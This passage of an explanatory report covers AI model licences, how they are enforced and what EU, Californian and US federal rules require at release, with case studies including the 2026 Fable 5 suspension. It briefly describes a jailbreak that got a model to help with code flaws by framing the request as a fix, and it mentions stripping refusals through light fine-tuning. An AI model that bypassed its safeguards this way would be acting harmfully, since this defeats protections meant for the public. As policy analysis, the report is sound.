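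Anyone who built on Ai2's work would also have to publish a report on the new model's intended uses, funding, energy consumption and data. Ai2 expected to enforce its terms mainly through community pressure and only secondarily through lawsuits, and it reserved the right to name violators on its website.

Ai2 planned to use the ImpACT licences first for its OLMo language models and their training data. But *OLMo* (2024) records that Ai2 released the models in February 2024 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Interconnects noted at the time that the training dataset, Dolma, was still under an ImpACT licence. In April, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, which requires little more than credit. Ai2's *Making a switch Dolma moves to ODC-BY* (2024) explains that researchers had found unexpected uses for the data, such as training multilingual models, and needed more flexible terms. Ai2 gave up the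 restrictions for its main release because they inconvenienced honest researchers, which is not evidence that they failed to prevent misuse.

### Community licences, Apache and MIT

Companies often call their custom terms a "community licence". The best-known examples are Meta's Llama licences, which allow free commercial use but forbid certain uses and include terms that protect Meta. Meta changed the rules on output after Llama 2, so customers have to read each new version.

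Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people use a model for any purpose, including business. Both require users to keep certain notices when passing on copies, and Apache also grants patent rights. Neither forbids surveillance, military use or removing a model's refusals, though the law still applies. The standard definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to discriminate against "fields of endeavor", so a licence with a list of forbidden uses does not qualify as open source.

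Some large developers have recently chosen simpler terms. OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Meta used it in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run locally. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Along with NVIDIA's new agreement, these releases suggest that some developers no longer think behavioural clauses are worth including. Moonshot, however, strengthened the clauses that bring in money. This is a small sample, but it does not suggest that commercial terms become more protective as models become more capable.

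### Selling a separate commercial licence

With dual licensing, a developer offers the same model on two sets of terms, usually a free licence for research or small users and a negotiated one for other businesses. MiniMax does this with M2.7, and Moonshot does it with K3 for large hosting companies.

Negotiation lets the developer vet each buyer, somewhat as trusted access does for a hosted model. The developer can ask what the buyer is making, refuse a surveillance company, or require a medical company to have doctors check the model's answers. It can also include terms for checking on the buyer later. Contractor and colleagues suggest annual audits or regular reports on use where violations would be hard to detect. A developer can't realistically demand these from thousands of strangers under a public licence.

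However, the licences don't oblige the developer to do this vetting. MiniMax tells businesses to email for permission but does not publish the conditions it will set. Moonshot's requirement depends on revenue, so a small company making something dangerous wouldn't have to apply. Criminals won't apply either, since they can already download the weights. Dual licensing can still improve the behaviour of legitimate businesses, particularly if the developer is willing to turn down paying customers.

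### A start-up that gives medical advice

Suppose a start-up wants to sell clinics a chatbot that answers patients' medical questions. It runs the model on its own servers, so the clinics never receive the weights. The model's licence determines what the start-up may do.

Under a non-commercial licence like MiniMax's, the start-up may not sell the chatbot without written permission. A free trial to attract buyers would probably also count as commercial use, since its main aim would be commercial advantage. A research-only licence would forbid the sale too, and some licences would forbid the product on two grounds. For example, Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model for studying DNA, forbid both commercial activities and clinical use.

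The start-up may sell the chatbot under a Llama licence, provided it does not engage in the unlicensed practice of medicine. Explaining what high blood pressure is would probably be fine, but telling a patient to change their medication might not be, depending on local law and whether a doctor is involved. The start-up must display "Built with Llama" and warn users of known dangers. If it later installed the model on a clinic's own computers, it would also have to give the clinic a copy of the licence. If a patient sued Meta over bad advice from the chatbot, the start-up would have to cover Meta's losses. A start-up based in Paris could not use a multimodal Llama 4 model.

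BigScience's RAIL forbids using the model "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", with no exception for licensed doctors or for a tool that has performed well in trials. The start-up could use the model for something else, such as booking appointments, but would have to include the full list of forbidden uses in its contracts with clinics. Related products may also need legal advice. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, written to help companies comply, recommends expert review even for a chatbot that counsels students.

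The MIT licence does not stop the start-up from selling the chatbot. If the start-up gives anyone a copy of the model, it must include the copyright and permission notices. This requirement does not apply while it only offers the chatbot as a hosted service.

| Licence | May it sell the chatbot? | What must it pass on? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial (MiniMax M2.7) | Only with written permission | With permission: "Built with MiniMax M2.7"; it must not allow forbidden uses |
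| Llama | Yes, unless it amounts to unlicensed medical practice | "Built with Llama" and warnings of known dangers; the licence too if it hands over the model |
| RAIL (BigScience) | No | For a permitted product: the forbidden uses, as binding terms, and a copy of the licence |
| MIT | Yes | Notices, if it hands over the model |

In each case, the start-up must also obey laws on medicine, privacy and consumer protection. The developer's permission is no defence if the chatbot harms a patient.

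The Llama clause separates qualified providers from unqualified ones, but mostly repeats the law. BigScience's ban adds protection where the law is weak, but also blocks careful companies along with careless ones. The start-up can avoid the ban by choosing an equally capable model under the MIT licence, so the ban makes patients safer only if it covers a model that is clearly better than the alternatives.

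## Do licence restrictions hold in practice?

A licence has to work on careless and dishonest users as well as those who read and obey it. For its restrictions to hold, users have to pass the terms on with the model, and the developer has to notice breaches and have a way to act on them. Even an unenforced term may deter people who don't want to risk a lawsuit. Terms are easier to enforce for hosted services than for published weights, where they mostly restrain companies that have something to lose.

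### Do users pass the terms on?

Behavioural-use clauses became common within a few years. In *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) examined more than 170,000 model repositories (online folders for models or software) on Hugging Face. By January 2024, 41,700 had a RAIL licence and another 3,566 had the Llama 2 licence, together about a quarter of the total. These figures are almost three years old, and they count only the licence labels on models, not whether anyone complied.

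In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "license drift" in software built on AI models. This is their term for the loss of obligations as work passes from one developer to the next. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, and checked that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. That left 6,999 models and 136,375 software repositories. They identified the software's licences with a scanning tool and used a table of rules to decide whether those licences were compatible with the model's.

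One study found licence conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a repository. In most of these, the model had a licence written for machine learning, which often restricts use, and the software had a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the software built on models with machine-learning licences kept the licence's obligations. For models with non-commercial licences, the figure was 6.7%.

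The 35.5% figure probably overstates how often people broke the terms. A program that refers to a model by its Hugging Face name usually downloads the model from Hugging Face at run time. The program's author can put their own code under MIT without claiming to change the model's licence. Jewitt and colleagues accept that the code may have a different licence, but they read machine-learning licences as requiring the software to include the original terms too. Whether leaving those terms out is a breach depends on the wording of each licence and on whether the program's author has distributed the model. Two older tables of rules, which weren't designed for these licences, gave conflict rates of 3.2% and 1.1%.

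Jewitt and colleagues also found that choosing a different licence for the software would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests carelessness more than defiance. Even so, someone who finds the software sees an MIT licence and may never learn that the licence for the model inside it forbids some uses.

The evidence is stronger for published adapted models, because these normally contain an altered version of the original weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of adapted models on Hugging Face with those of the original models. When developers changed the licence on a model based on Google's Gemma, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. The study suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of enforcement. But the same pattern would appear if developers didn't understand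 the licences. One of the four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed said people found it difficult to tell licences apart.

### Can the developer see a breach?

Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer usually learns of a breach only if the user reveals it. The best-known breach of Llama's terms became known because researchers published a paper about it. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had adapted a Llama model to process intelligence and support military decisions, calling the result ChatBIT. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic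 warfare.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms on a public model.

It is unclear which licence terms applied, because reports differ on which model was used. Reuters named it as Llama 2 13B but said Meta had released it in February 2023, when only the original LLaMA existed. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. If it was the original, the research-only licence applied, and the researchers could have used a leaked copy without agreeing to any terms.

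The harm is also uncertain. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT was able to do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pineau had an interest in playing the case down, but the army could have used a Chinese model instead. The case is good evidence that a ban on military use doesn't stop an army, but it does little to show that the army gained much by ignoring the ban.

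A developer that hosts its model sees far more of how it is used than one that releases the weights. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Misuse did not necessarily rise eightfold. The company may have gained users or improved its detection, and the total includes bans for other violations, such as using the service from an unsupported country. Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. The true number of mistaken bans is probably higher, since most banned users never appealed.

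Developers often close accounts only after much of the damage is done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. One Russian espionage group had used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations. It had stolen over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Closing the group's accounts could make its next attack harder but could not recover the records.

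Criminals can also gain access through an honest customer's account. In the same report, Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Others return after a ban or move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT and used it to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models.

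Developers look harder for some kinds of breach than for others. In 2024, Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford found that models would readily give medical, legal and financial advice, even though the terms restricted it. A user who hadn't read the terms would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Can the developer enforce its terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that, under US law, a developer that finds a breach of its licence terms may have no legal right to enforce them.

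A software licence normally relies on copyright, so someone who breaks its conditions may be copying the program illegally. If the developer has no copyright in its model, nobody needs its permission to copy the weights, so withdrawing permission has no effect.

US copyright protects only works with a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register images that someone made just by typing a prompt, because the machine controls how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning probably excludes weights. They add that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

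A developer could argue that copyright should cover weights because it covers object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which people can't easily read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could instead claim its training data as a creative compilation, but most developers scrape that data from the internet and filter it automatically. It could also train a model to memorise the company's own writing and then claim copyright in that writing. This argument would be awkward for an AI company, because authors who sue such companies also argue that models contain their work.

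Developers have an even weaker claim to a model's outputs. Most disclaim ownership of them or assign them to the user, so they can hardly sue for infringement when a competitor trains on those outputs.

Even a valid copyright might not let a developer enforce every clause of a licence as a copyright claim. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from promises that the user makes in return. A developer can enforce a promise only under contract law. A ban on giving medical advice has little to do with copying, so a court might well treat it as a promise.

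More recent rulings have dealt with what weights contain rather than whether the developer owns them. Conventus Law reports that on 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled against Suno, an AI music generator company, over six compositions, holding among other things that its model reproduced the songs by memorising them. An English court took a different view of the image model Stable Diffusion. According to *Getty v Stability*, a commentary by the consultancy ITLawCo, that judgment makes it safer for developers to distribute and license weights.

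Neither ruling does much to counter Henderson and Lemley's argument. If a model contains copies of songs, the rights to those songs belong to the songwriters, who might object to the developer sharing the model. If the weights are not copies of the training data, the developer has less to fear from other people's copyright claims, but it still needs to show that it holds copyright in the weights.

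A licence can be enforced as a contract even if copyright doesn't protect the model, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a company accepts a licence, adapts the model and publishes the result under the MIT licence. The developer may have a claim against the company, but a stranger who downloads the new version has no agreement with the developer. A flow-down clause is meant to solve this by requiring a new agreement at each step, so it fails as soon as one person leaves the terms out.

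Henderson and Lemley argue that licence terms may be hard to enforce even between the developer and the original licensee. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. Bans on building competing models may also conflict with antitrust law, so clauses that protect developers' revenue may be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use.

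A signed agreement between two companies is a stronger basis for a lawsuit. In 2021, the legal publisher Fastcase licensed its database to a start-up called Alexi, and later sued, alleging that Alexi had used the data to build a competing AI product. LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase asked for damages, Alexi's gains, a permanent injunction (a court order to stop) and the destruction of the model's weights. Alexi denied any breach and, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), argued that the agreement was never meant to prevent such a use. The case concerns a licence for data, but a model developer could make similar demands of a company that had signed a commercial licence. Fastcase also claimed that Alexi had misused trade secrets, a claim that would be hard to make about weights that anyone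 can download.

### Which remedies remain?

McDuff and colleagues list two penalties for someone who accepts a licence and then breaks it: an injunction and damages. Damages may be small, because courts usually base them on the claimant's own loss. A developer that gave its model away loses little when a user harasses a stranger with it, and the stranger who is harmed is not a party to the licence. An injunction would be more useful, but only against someone who has to obey the court, and an American court would have little power over a Chinese military academy.

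A developer that can't reach the user can ask websites to remove copies of the model. US law gives websites a strong incentive to comply with copyright notices, even when the copyright is unproven. Meta sent such notices after the LLaMA leak but, according to Henderson and Lemley, eventually gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. Takedowns are more useful against a single adapted model, such as one for making sexual images of real people, than against a popular model with thousands of copies.

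As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use term. They thought Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases, because people had used it to make sexual images of others without consent, which its licence prohibited. They doubted that cost explained the lack of lawsuits, since some of these developers are among the world's largest companies, and suspected that the legal case was weak. Developers may also have held back because they would probably win little money and a lawsuit would draw attention to what people were doing with their models.

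Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on a licence. San Francisco's city attorney used California's law on business practices to sue the owners of websites that had misused open image models. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, in which legislators rather than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### Do the terms deter anyone?

McDuff and colleagues argue that restrictions deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because companies have lawyers who make sure they comply with the agreements they accept. They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible, because few businesses would want to go through an expensive lawsuit to find out whether Henderson and Lemley are right, even if they might win. Jewitt and colleagues point out that Ross Intelligence, another legal start-up, closed under the cost of defending itself against Thomson Reuters, long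 before a final judgment.

Individuals also take licences seriously. One MiniMax user, for example, asked whether writing an app with M2.7's help required permission. Contractor and colleagues hoped licences, alongside legislation, would help create norms of responsible behaviour. For instance, an engineer who objects to a surveillance project could cite a written ban to help persuade a manager.

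Terms also let the developer of a hosted service turn away customers without showing that they broke the law. In January 2024, a group promoting Dean Phillips for US president used OpenAI's technology to create a bot that imitated him in conversations with voters. OpenAI banned the bot developer's account, citing its usage policies.

Established companies don't always obey a model's terms when they stand to gain a lot. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Moonshot and MiniMax both put restrictions on the models they publish themselves. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* notes that Anthropic accused the three of breaking its terms of service, but not of anything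 definitively illegal. If the accusation is true, the terms did little to deter companies that were based abroad and competing directly with Anthropic.

The opposite complaint is that broad terms deter safety researchers, who often have to do things that resemble misuse, such as provoking harmful answers or removing a model's refusals. Midjourney, which makes a hosted image generator, once warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were investigating whether image models reproduced copyrighted material. Henderson and Lemley report that Midjourney removed the wording after researchers complained about its chilling effect. They also report that OpenAI threatened to ban people who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

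If a lawyer at an honest company can't tell whether a licence clause covers a product, they may advise against using the model, even if the developer would not have objected. Broad wording can therefore deter honest users while stopping few malicious ones, though it may still prevent harm by companies that would otherwise have been reckless.

Developers could make licences less likely to discourage safety research by writing narrower clauses and promising not to punish research done in good faith. For published weights, this exemption would barely help malicious users, who already ignore the restrictions. On a hosted service, attackers could pose as researchers to keep their accounts, so the developer would need to vet anyone who claimed the exemption.

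## What do law and government require at commercial release?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor California requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, but both impose duties on developers who make one available to others. A free release can trigger the same duties as a paid one. The US federal government has no licensing law for AI models either, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6.

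### When the EU's AI Act starts to apply

The *EU AI Act* (2024) has two exemptions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), covers models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university that trains a model only to study proteins, and shares it with other scientists for that purpose, would probably qualify. A company that lets scientists try its general chatbot probably would not, because it did not build the chatbot only for science.

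Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market, such as red teaming an unreleased model in-house. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Developers must comply with the Act once they place a former research model on the market, according to the European Union's *Recital 97* (2024), one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act.

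"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as offering the model through an API, a chatbot or a download page. The rules can also apply to an unreleased model if the developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it provides to others.

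The Act therefore has no separate trigger for the move from research terms to commercial ones. Suppose a company gives European researchers a general-purpose model under a research-only licence, then sells licences to businesses a year later. If the first release was already part of the company's commercial activity, its duties under the Act began then. The Commission says that whether a release is commercial needs to be assessed case by case. Labelling it a "research preview" would not be enough to decide the question. Supplying Mythos Preview to a Glasswing partner in the EU would probably have counted as commercial activity, since the partners were eventually going to pay for it.

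Developers outside the EU can also have duties under the Act. If an American company builds another developer's model into an app and sells the app in Europe, the Commission treats that developer as the model's provider, the party responsible for complying. This doesn't apply if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. Meta's Llama 4 policy probably doesn't meet that condition for the multimodal models, because it lets Europeans use finished products that contain them.

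### What the provider of a model must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's threshold for counting a model as general-purpose is 10²³.

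A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 8.4 × 10²³ calculations. The model would therefore count as a general-purpose model but fall far below the threshold for systemic risk.

A company that adapts someone else's model may become the provider of a new one. As a guide, the Commission says this happens if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the largest Llama 2 model, that means training on roughly another 670 billion tokens, so a start-up that trains it on a few thousand medical documents would be far below that threshold.

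This rule spares small companies much paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little training that someone could do it and publish a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, yet not take on a provider's duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach its threshold, and says its approach may change as the technology and market evolve.

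The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test a model, require the provider to reduce its risks or order a recall. A recall would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

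The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, though they show how it intends to enforce the Act. Courts may read the Act differently.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It left the research exemptions and the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, but postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. Those rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A start-up that sells a medical chatbot may therefore have until August 2028 to meet the high-risk rules, although the developer of the underlying model already has duties. Existing medical law applies to the start-up in the meantime.

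### A ban that depends on safeguards

The same regulation added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such content, or if its design makes such content a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

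For this kind of misuse, the legality of a release can therefore depend on the safety work done beforehand. The European Union's examples of suitable safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. It expects safeguards to match the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough now may be inadequate a year later.

It is less clear how the ban applies to published weights. The foreseeability test covers only images that users can make "without requiring significant technical modification". Many people who misused open image models first fine-tuned them to depict a particular person, and a court might or might not consider that a significant modification. The ban also refers to AI systems rather than models, so a developer that publishes only weights may argue that it hasn't supplied a system. But the regulation's explanatory notes mention open-source releases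 in discussing how developers should respond to misuse, which suggests lawmakers did not mean to exclude such releases altogether.

### Why a research-only licence does not count as open source

Under the AI Act, providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk.

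To qualify for the exemption for open models, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must also let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission explains that a licence fails if any of these rights is missing, so a research-only or non-commercial licence fails because it restricts use. The exemption exists because open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and businesses can contribute little to growth with a model they may not use. The developer can't charge for the model either, so a dual licence that is free for academics but not for businesses also fails.

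The Commission allows more safety restrictions in a licence than the standard definition of open-source software does. It accepts specific limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the limits are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to licences described earlier.

| Licence | Would it qualify? | Main reason |
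|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | No | Businesses need permission for commercial use |
| Llama 2 | No | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |
| Kimi K3 | No | Larger hosting companies need a separate agreement |
| BigScience RAIL | Unclear | Safety limits are allowed, but a total ban on medical advice may be disproportionate |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | It grants all four rights |

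A cautious developer that puts a model on the market under a research-only licence can therefore have more paperwork than one that lets anyone sell products built on its model. It is reasonable for the law not to set lighter requirements for research-only licences, even if they are meant as a safety measure, because they do little to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Who pays when a model causes injury

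The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a business's lost profits.

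Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model would normally be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid product would be liable for that product. An open-source licence alone does not guarantee the exemption. A court could decide that a release similar to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, was part of a company's business.

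Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, so a patient could still claim for an injury even if the licence offered the model "as is". However, companies can agree which of them finally bears the cost. If bad advice from a medical chatbot injured a patient, the patient could claim against the start-up that sold it. If the fault lay in the model, the patient could also claim against the model's developer, which might then recover its losses from the start-up under an indemnity in the licence.

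The rules may also help victims of deliberate misuse. If a defect and a crime both contribute to an injury, the crime does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. But the victim must show that the model was defective, and courts have not yet decided when weak safeguards amount to a defect under the new directive. A forger's victim would have a harder case than a patient who received dangerous advice from a medical product. Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, so procedures may differ.

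### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. To "deploy" such a model means to make it available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and it does not distinguish between free and paid access.

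Under this definition, giving an outside laboratory a model to red-team is not deployment. The Glasswing partners, by contrast, mainly used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. If Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, Anthropic probably deployed it in April, two months before it sold Fable 5 to the public. A research preview like DALL·E 2's would be harder to classify today, because OpenAI wanted to learn from its users but the artists and designers among them mostly wanted to make images.

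A developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million the year before, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved in them. A system card can serve as this report.

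Some duties start before deployment. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, including when they use a model extensively in-house. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

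Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety thresholds and decides whether it has met them. The law sets no minimum level of safety, although it bars these developers from making materially misleading statements about the result. It gives the public more information, but developers' assessment of their own models remains a problem.

The law also covers only very large harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. It doesn't cover forged nude photographs or most scams. In judging catastrophic risk, a developer can disregard information its model provides if that information is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same ones, which prevents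 one way that small increases in risk could add up unnoticed.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

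### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which required federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use this process to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

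The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. This review would come before even a limited preview. The order sets no limit on the additional wait between that preview and general release.

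The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This doesn't rule out the government stopping a release, because its powers under other laws are unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but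 Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone.

The government said it was concerned that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

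This argument from marginal risk was good if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. The government did not publish its evidence or the standard it applied, so outsiders could not judge whether it knew of something worse. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because no developer could prevent every jailbreak. But Fable 5's safeguards were part of Anthropic's case for selling the model, so the government could legitimately be concerned about a way past them.

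Anthropic's history with the administration made the motive for the directive harder to judge. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought contract terms barring their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote on X that it was unclear whether the new directive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company, arguing that it had supplied the legal basis for the directive by marketing its own products as dangerous.

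In late June, the government first restored limited access by letting Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. Anthropic also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. This might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

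The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The firm advised companies to consider whether they need to check their AI users' nationality. A developer that could check nationality could have kept serving Americans in June, though its foreign customers would still have lost access.

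### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model.

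OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent the government the names of potential customers and received feedback on them. They also reported that customers needed government clearance before using the model. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had "shared" their participation with the government.

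OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model, below Critical, the highest level of danger by the company's own standards, because in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The company planned two more weeks of human testing before the general release of GPT-5.6, which came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

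OpenAI complied but objected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the process was "not our preferred long term model". The company said publicly that such government access should not become the "long-term default", and that it had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach more customers within weeks.

### When voluntary review works like a permit

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and it cited no law requiring it to wait. But two weeks earlier, the government had forced its main rival to withdraw two models at a few hours' notice. OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same treatment if it refused, though nobody outside the government knows whether the government would have done so. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable shutdown, so fear was probably not its only reason for cooperating.

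In practice, the request worked much like a temporary permit. Officials reviewed the model and commented on the list of customers, and OpenAI waited before selling it to everyone else. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the broader approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A formal permit system would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worried that, without these, officials could favour some companies over others. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration makes that worry more credible, though it doesn't prove that officials acted unfairly.

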